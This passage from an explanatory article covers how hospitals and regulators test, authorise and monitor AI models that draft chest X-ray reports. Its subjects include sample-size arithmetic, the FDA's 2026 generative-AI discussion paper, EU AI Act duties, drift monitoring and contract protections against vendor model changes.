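The kidney model's drop from 0.90 to 0.50 is a strong reason to test at every hospital, and to test again whenever the scanners, patients or model change. A good result from elsewhere, or from two years ago, would not have predicted this drop.

The time required is a serious objection. A small hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a week would need 16 months to collect 6,950, and the vendor might well have replaced the model by then. The hospital's two or three radiologists would also have to spend 290 hours reading the X-rays. If every hospital had to do this, only large ones could use such models, although small ones often have the worst shortages of radiologists.

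A small hospital can detect a large drop in a model's sensitivity without measuring the sensitivity precisely. Suppose it collects 30 patients with confirmed pneumonia and doesn't proceed if the model detects fewer than 24 of them. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail this test about 3% of the time, and one whose sensitivity had fallen to 50% would pass less than once in 1,000 tests. If pneumonia affects one patient in ten, the hospital could find 30 cases in about three weeks.

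A model whose sensitivity had slipped to 80% would still pass this test about six times in ten. To detect such a decline, small hospitals would have to pool their cases, ideally with others that use the same scanners and the same version of the model. Pooled results can hide one hospital's failure, so each should still run its own 30-case test. It could repeat that test after every change to the model or the equipment, and use the pooled results for precise estimates.

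## Regulatory approval, monitoring and changes to the underlying model

Even if a hospital is satisfied with its own tests of a model, it needs to check that the vendor is allowed to sell it. In the United States, a model that drafts reports from X-rays needs FDA authorisation because it analyses a medical image, and no such model appears to have it yet. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. A generative device produces new content, such as a paragraph, instead of choosing from a fixed set of outputs.

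### What the FDA has authorised

That "none" may depend on the definition of generative AI. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc, a company that follows up patients between visits. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) says the product contains a language model that conducts the conversation, while a fixed protocol makes the medical decisions. This is Innolitics' own reading of the clearance, and the company helps vendors get devices authorised. If it is right, the FDA may not count the product as generative. In August, MedTech Dive had reported more cautiously that "most" authorised AI devices do not use generative AI. Whether or not UpDoc's product counts as generative, its clearance is a poor precedent for the X-ray model, whose language model writes the medical findings itself.

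A device can also contain a foundation model without being generative. A vendor could take the image encoder from a model such as MedGemma, train a classifier on top of it and sell software that returns only a score for a collapsed lung. The spokesperson's statement does not show how many of the 1,500 devices work this way.

The FDA's radiology panel reviewed 76.5% of the 1,430 records on the agency's list of AI devices up to December 2025, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release about a study by the company's founder. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that most AI devices were cleared because the FDA found them "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Because no drafting model has been authorised, the first vendor may have to use the De Novo route,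 which is for new kinds of device.

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to Cognita Chest X-Ray in March 2026, and that Aidoc announced one for its First Read tool in June. Both draft preliminary findings from chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. The designation helps a company develop a promising device and take it through FDA review, but it does not mean that the FDA has cleared or approved the device. Hospitals should therefore treat "FDA breakthrough" in a brochure as a statement about the product's potential.

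A few generative products can reach patients without authorisation. MedTech Dive describes an FDA pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data while exempt from the usual premarket requirements. The hospital should ask for the product's authorisation number and intended use. If the product has no authorisation, the hospital should ask which study or pilot would make its use lawful. A hospital buying a product can't rely on Northwestern's experience to answer this, because Northwestern built its own model.

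### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not even draft guidance, according to the FDA's introductory web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later. Hospitals can still use the new paper's tests, although vendors cannot claim to comply with it.

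The FDA recognizes that nobody can test every input to a device that accepts free text. Nobody can test doctors on every case either, so they take exams, work under supervision and are checked again later. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" assessment for devices, which would require more evidence for riskier ones.

It would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. In the FDA's examples, which Innolitics reproduces, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit carries a lot, although both are only information. An instruction still counts as an instruction if the software adds "talk to your doctor".

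The X-ray product could move along the first axis with small changes to its design:

| What the product does | Likely place on the first axis |
|---|---|
| Drafts "patchy shadowing at the right lung base" for a radiologist | Non-directive information |
| Adds "recommend CT within two weeks" | Information that directs action |
| Prepares the CT order for the radiologist to approve | Action under supervision |
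| Sends the report to the ward and orders the CT by itself | Autonomous action |

The second axis depends on the finding. A wrong remark about a healed rib fracture does little harm, but a missed tumour or collapsed lung can kill. The drafting model belongs near the non-directive end of the first axis and, because of its worst errors, near the severe end of the second. The radiologist's supervision reduces the risk, but only if she actually compares the draft with the film. The software is more dangerous if an emergency doctor acts on the draft at night before any radiologist has seen it. The FDA also asks about this situation, since a generalist may be less able than a specialist to spot a wrong output.

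Covington notes that the FDA has not matched regions of the grid to particular tests or to its existing device classes, so vendors cannot yet tell from a product's place on the grid what evidence to submit. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design around the categories instead of the actual risk. The table above suggests how easily that could happen, because deleting one recommended scan moves the product into a lower-risk category without improving its reading of the film.

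### Ten things to benchmark

The first stage of the proposed assessment is benchmarking, which means large numbers of standard tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which the FDA would choose according to the device:

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | False reassurance, late warnings, needless alarms |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Users who talk the model out of its role; needless refusals |
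| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence on contested or outdated information |
| Clinical | Knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions |
| Clinical | Gathering and analysing information | Incomplete lists of diagnoses; settling on one too early |
| Clinical | Measurements | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical | Communication | Clarity, coercive language, automation bias |
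| Generalisability | Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, inputs in a different order |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy |
| Agentic | Multi-step action | Errors in other software; pauses for a human before irreversible steps |

Explanation is not one of the ten elements, so a vendor could apparently satisfy them all with a model whose stated reasons had nothing to do with its outputs. This is close to Alex John London's position that good evidence of performance matters more than knowing the mechanism. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that with generative models "we're moving past a place where you can really see completely under the hood." Explanation still matters indirectly, because the FDA considers whether the user can judge an output independently. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach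 for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this resembles the independent-review criterion in the agency's decision-support guidance. For most X-ray findings, the radiologist can judge the output independently by looking at the film.

Unfamiliar cases are better covered, since calibration, robustness and subgroups are all relevant to them. But rewording a familiar case doesn't make it unfamiliar, and the listed subgroups suit a chatbot better than an X-ray service because they include accents but not scanners.

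Multimodality has no element of its own either, although the FDA had earlier asked its advisory committee what performance measures multimodal systems need. This gap is serious for the drafting model. A language model that was never given an X-ray beat leading multimodal models on a public set of chest X-ray questions, so a vendor's model could do well on a weak benchmark while barely using the image. The hospital should run its own tests with swapped and missing images, whatever the regulator eventually requires.

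Innolitics reports that the FDA wants vendors to set their methods and pass marks in advance, and to use graders who are independent of both the vendor and the foundation model's developer. A language model used as a grader would need the same independence. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, complains that the FDA does not first address how a manufacturer should specify what a device with variable outputs is supposed to do. Without that specification, it is hard to say what counts as a pass.

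### Confirmation with real patients

Benchmarks can't fully predict how a device will perform in care, so the second stage would confirm the results in one or more of five ways, in rising order of rigour:

1. Test the device on data from past patients.
2. Run it silently on current ones.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, sometimes with random assignment.

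The FDA would not demand a prospective study of every device. For the X-ray model, using actors would add little, but the hospital should run the first two methods, tests on past cases and a silent trial, anyway. The vendor's versions might be enough for approval, but the hospital might still learn little from them about how the model performs with its own scanners and referral notes.

Many generated reports have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing them with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the work of a "median clinician". These standards differ greatly, since a draft could match the average radiologist and still miss a nodule that a panel of three would have found. Digital Health Insights also asks how the average-clinician standard would fit with legal liability for harm.

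In both stages the vendor would have to test the finished product, including its prompts, filters and screens, and not just the foundation model inside it. This is sensible because a good score for Gemma or GPT-5 is weak evidence of how well a product will work if it resizes the film, adds three old reports and instructs the model to keep its drafts short.

However, the vendor may know little about the foundation model if another company made it. The FDA therefore proposes a voluntary "master file", in which the developer would confidentially describe the model's training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's promises about updates. Vendors could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Filing it would not authorise the model for any use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the vendor would still have to prove that its own device was safe and effective.

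A master file would help the regulator more than the hospital, because the hospital could not read it. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. A hospital that wants to know which patients were in the training data still has to find out from its vendor.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the vendor monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, has argued for this trade since 2024. It says that a study before sale examines one version of a model in one population and may cost more than a young company can afford, while monitoring continues as patients and software change and can catch failures that nobody predicted. When the FDA asked for comments on monitoring in 2025, it said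 that tests on past data and static benchmarks are not meant to predict behaviour in changing clinical settings, according to Medical Device Network.

A smaller test would give patients less protection. As in the hospital's own tests, finding no critical errors in 300 drafts still allows a rate of one in 100, while finding none in 3,000 allows about one in 1,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the FDA accepts the smaller test and ten hospitals then produce 1,000 drafts a week each. Up to 100 drafts a week could contain a critical error, compared with about 10 after the larger test. If each hospital reviews 50 drafts a week, together they will grade the 2,700 drafts that the smaller test left out in less than six weeks. In that time, the model could write nearly 600 drafts with critical errors, which the radiologists would have to catch.

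Monitoring can supply evidence quickly, but patients bear the risk while it accumulates. That risk is easiest to justify for problems that only appear in use, such as radiologists who gradually stop checking the model's output. It is hard to justify for problems the vendor could have found by testing the model on more old films, which would have put nobody at risk.

The trade also works only if the monitoring happens and has consequences. Lenz writes that the FDA's device centre has been reluctant to use its existing guidance allowing a similar trade, and that the new monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience "that's not always happening." When the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices, patients called for stronger reporting,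 while industry groups opposed universal requirements after sale, according to MedTech Dive. If the FDA required less evidence before sale and could not enforce monitoring afterwards, patients would be worse off.

The new paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they disagree widely. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want makers held responsible for safety and performance because, they argue, makers are best placed to evaluate their own products. The Chamber of Commerce wants requirements, including monitoring, to rise gradually with risk. These positions are compatible in principle. It is harder to decide who should be responsible when a fault appears at only one hospital, perhaps because of its unusual scanner or badly filled-in referral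 notes. The hospital can't repair the model itself, and the vendor needs the hospital's data to see the problem.

### Duties in the European Union

In the EU, the drafting model would need approval under medical device law, which requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The amended AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will also apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original text required. The vendor will then have to collect and analyse data on the model's performance throughout its life. The hospital will have to monitor the model according to the instructions for use, report serious incidents and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

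The European Commission's proposal to move medical devices to a different part of the Act's annex could change this again, because most of these duties would then apply to manufacturers only through device law. A hospital that signs a contract running past 2028 can't be sure which rules will apply, so it should include monitoring and logging in the contract. Six months of logs would also be too short for a tumour discovered a year after the X-ray.

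### What to monitor

The FDA's paper describes three kinds of monitoring: watching for drift, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and repeating the original benchmarks. Drift is a gradual change in performance, whether it comes from the patients, the equipment or the software.

Signs of drift are cheap to collect. The hospital can count how many films come from each scanner, how often the referral note is missing, how many drafts report each finding and how much radiologists edit. But a change in these counts is hard to interpret. Among the 1,000 illustrative emergency patients, 135 drafts reported pneumonia. Suppose that the count rises to 169 in another 1,000. Chance alone would rarely produce such a jump, so the monitor raises an alarm. Yet if a bad winter has increased the prevalence of pneumonia from 10% to 14%, an unchanged model would produce exactly that number:

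0.90 × 140 + 0.05 × 860 = 169

Conversely, a model might miss more real pneumonia and report more false cases, so that the total stays at 135 and the monitor triggers no alert. Edits are just as ambiguous, because radiologists who change less may be getting better drafts or may be checking them less carefully.

A hospital can find out what such an alarm means only by comparing the model's drafts with the truth, which is the purpose of sampled review. Each week a radiologist reads 50 randomly chosen films before seeing the drafts, then grades the drafts. Suppose that 1% of drafts normally contain a critical error and an update raises this to 3%. Among the 200 drafts graded over four weeks, the radiologist should find about two with critical errors at the old rate and six at the new one. If the hospital investigates whenever the radiologist finds five or more, it will have a false alarm in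 about 5% of four-week periods at the old rate and a 72% chance of detecting the increase in the first four weeks after the update. In those four weeks the model will have written 4,000 drafts, with about 80 more containing critical errors than at the old rate.

Reviewing more drafts would shorten the delay, and so would adding drafts that later events call into question, such as those that a CT scan contradicts. Staff find more errors per hour in these extra cases, but they must exclude them from the error rate estimate because the cases are not a random sample.

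In repeated benchmarking, the hospital runs the model every month on a fixed set of old films with agreed answers. Because the films are the same each time, a lower score suggests that the software has changed. If the score holds steady while sampled review finds more errors, the patients, the scanners or the notes have probably changed. The hospital needs both methods to tell these causes apart. It should keep the films from the vendor, which might train the model on them, and occasionally add recent ones.

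The FDA asks whether software agents could do some of this work. They might help pick out drafts for people to read, but language models have so far been poor at finding clinically relevant errors in X-ray reports. For small hospitals, sharing the work may be more useful. In testimony to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (ACR) recommended building on its existing registries and monitoring programmes. Pooling results from hospitals that use the same model could reveal a fault long before any single hospital would notice it, if the registry records which version each hospital was using.

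### When the supplier changes the model

A drafting product can change even when neither the hospital nor the vendor has touched it. If the vendor rents its foundation model from another company's cloud service, that company can alter the model overnight while the product keeps its name and version number. In its paper, the FDA distinguishes such changes from the vendor's own updates and from models that keep evolving, and asks how vendors should detect and evaluate them. The paper's options for controlling changes range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to prior FDA authorisation.

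The simplest protection is version pinning, in which the vendor's software always requests one dated version of the model. However, suppliers eventually retire old versions, and a pinned model gets no repairs. The vendor can also still rewrite the prompt, include different old reports or resize the films differently, any of which may change the drafts as much as a new model would. The contract should therefore pin the whole configuration and require the vendor to record every change to it.

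The contract should also require enough notice of any change for the hospital to run the old and new versions side by side. The vendor cannot warn the hospital about a change if its own supplier has not told it, so somebody has to check for unannounced changes. In 2024 Innolitics proposed rerunning a fixed performance test every night. Such a test has to compare the findings rather than the wording, and allow for the usual variation between repeated drafts.

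When a new version arrives, the hospital should run both versions on the same films. Suppose it does this with 500:

| Illustrative numbers | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 425 | 25 | 450 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 435 | 65 | 500 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. Both versions were tested on the same films, so only the 35 on which they differ matter for the comparison. The new version got 25 of these wrong and the old version got 10 wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. Chance could easily explain the same drop if it were between two different sets of 500 patients. Radiologists should then read the 25 new errors, since a few missed collapsed lungs would outweigh many small improvements. They should check for new errors even when an update raises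 average accuracy.

A new version also needs to go through the tests of image use, unfamiliar cases and explanations again. For instance, if a supplier makes its model more agreeable, the model might become more likely to accept a misleading referral note, even if its score on ordinary films does not fall.

American vendors can get approval for some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to Hogan Lovells, the FDA expects the plan to define how far the model may shift without a new submission, and to include notice to users and monitoring across institutions and populations. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the EU's AI Act similarly exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider specified them at the first one.

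Such plans work well for changes that the vendor controls, such as yearly retraining on new films, but much less well for a supplier's update, because the vendor can't describe in advance what another company will do. A vendor could instead promise to release a new version only if it passes a fixed set of tests, but those tests would have to catch faults that nobody had thought of. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. Cassidy is taking comments until 1 December 2026.

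The hospital should also name the person who can switch the model off, set the error rate at which they must do so, and make sure the vendor can restore the previous version. If the supplier has already withdrawn that version, radiologists will have to report without drafts. In the earlier illustration, drafts saved the department 500 minutes a week on 1,000 films. Unless someone has time to make up those minutes, the hospital will be under pressure to keep using a faulty model.
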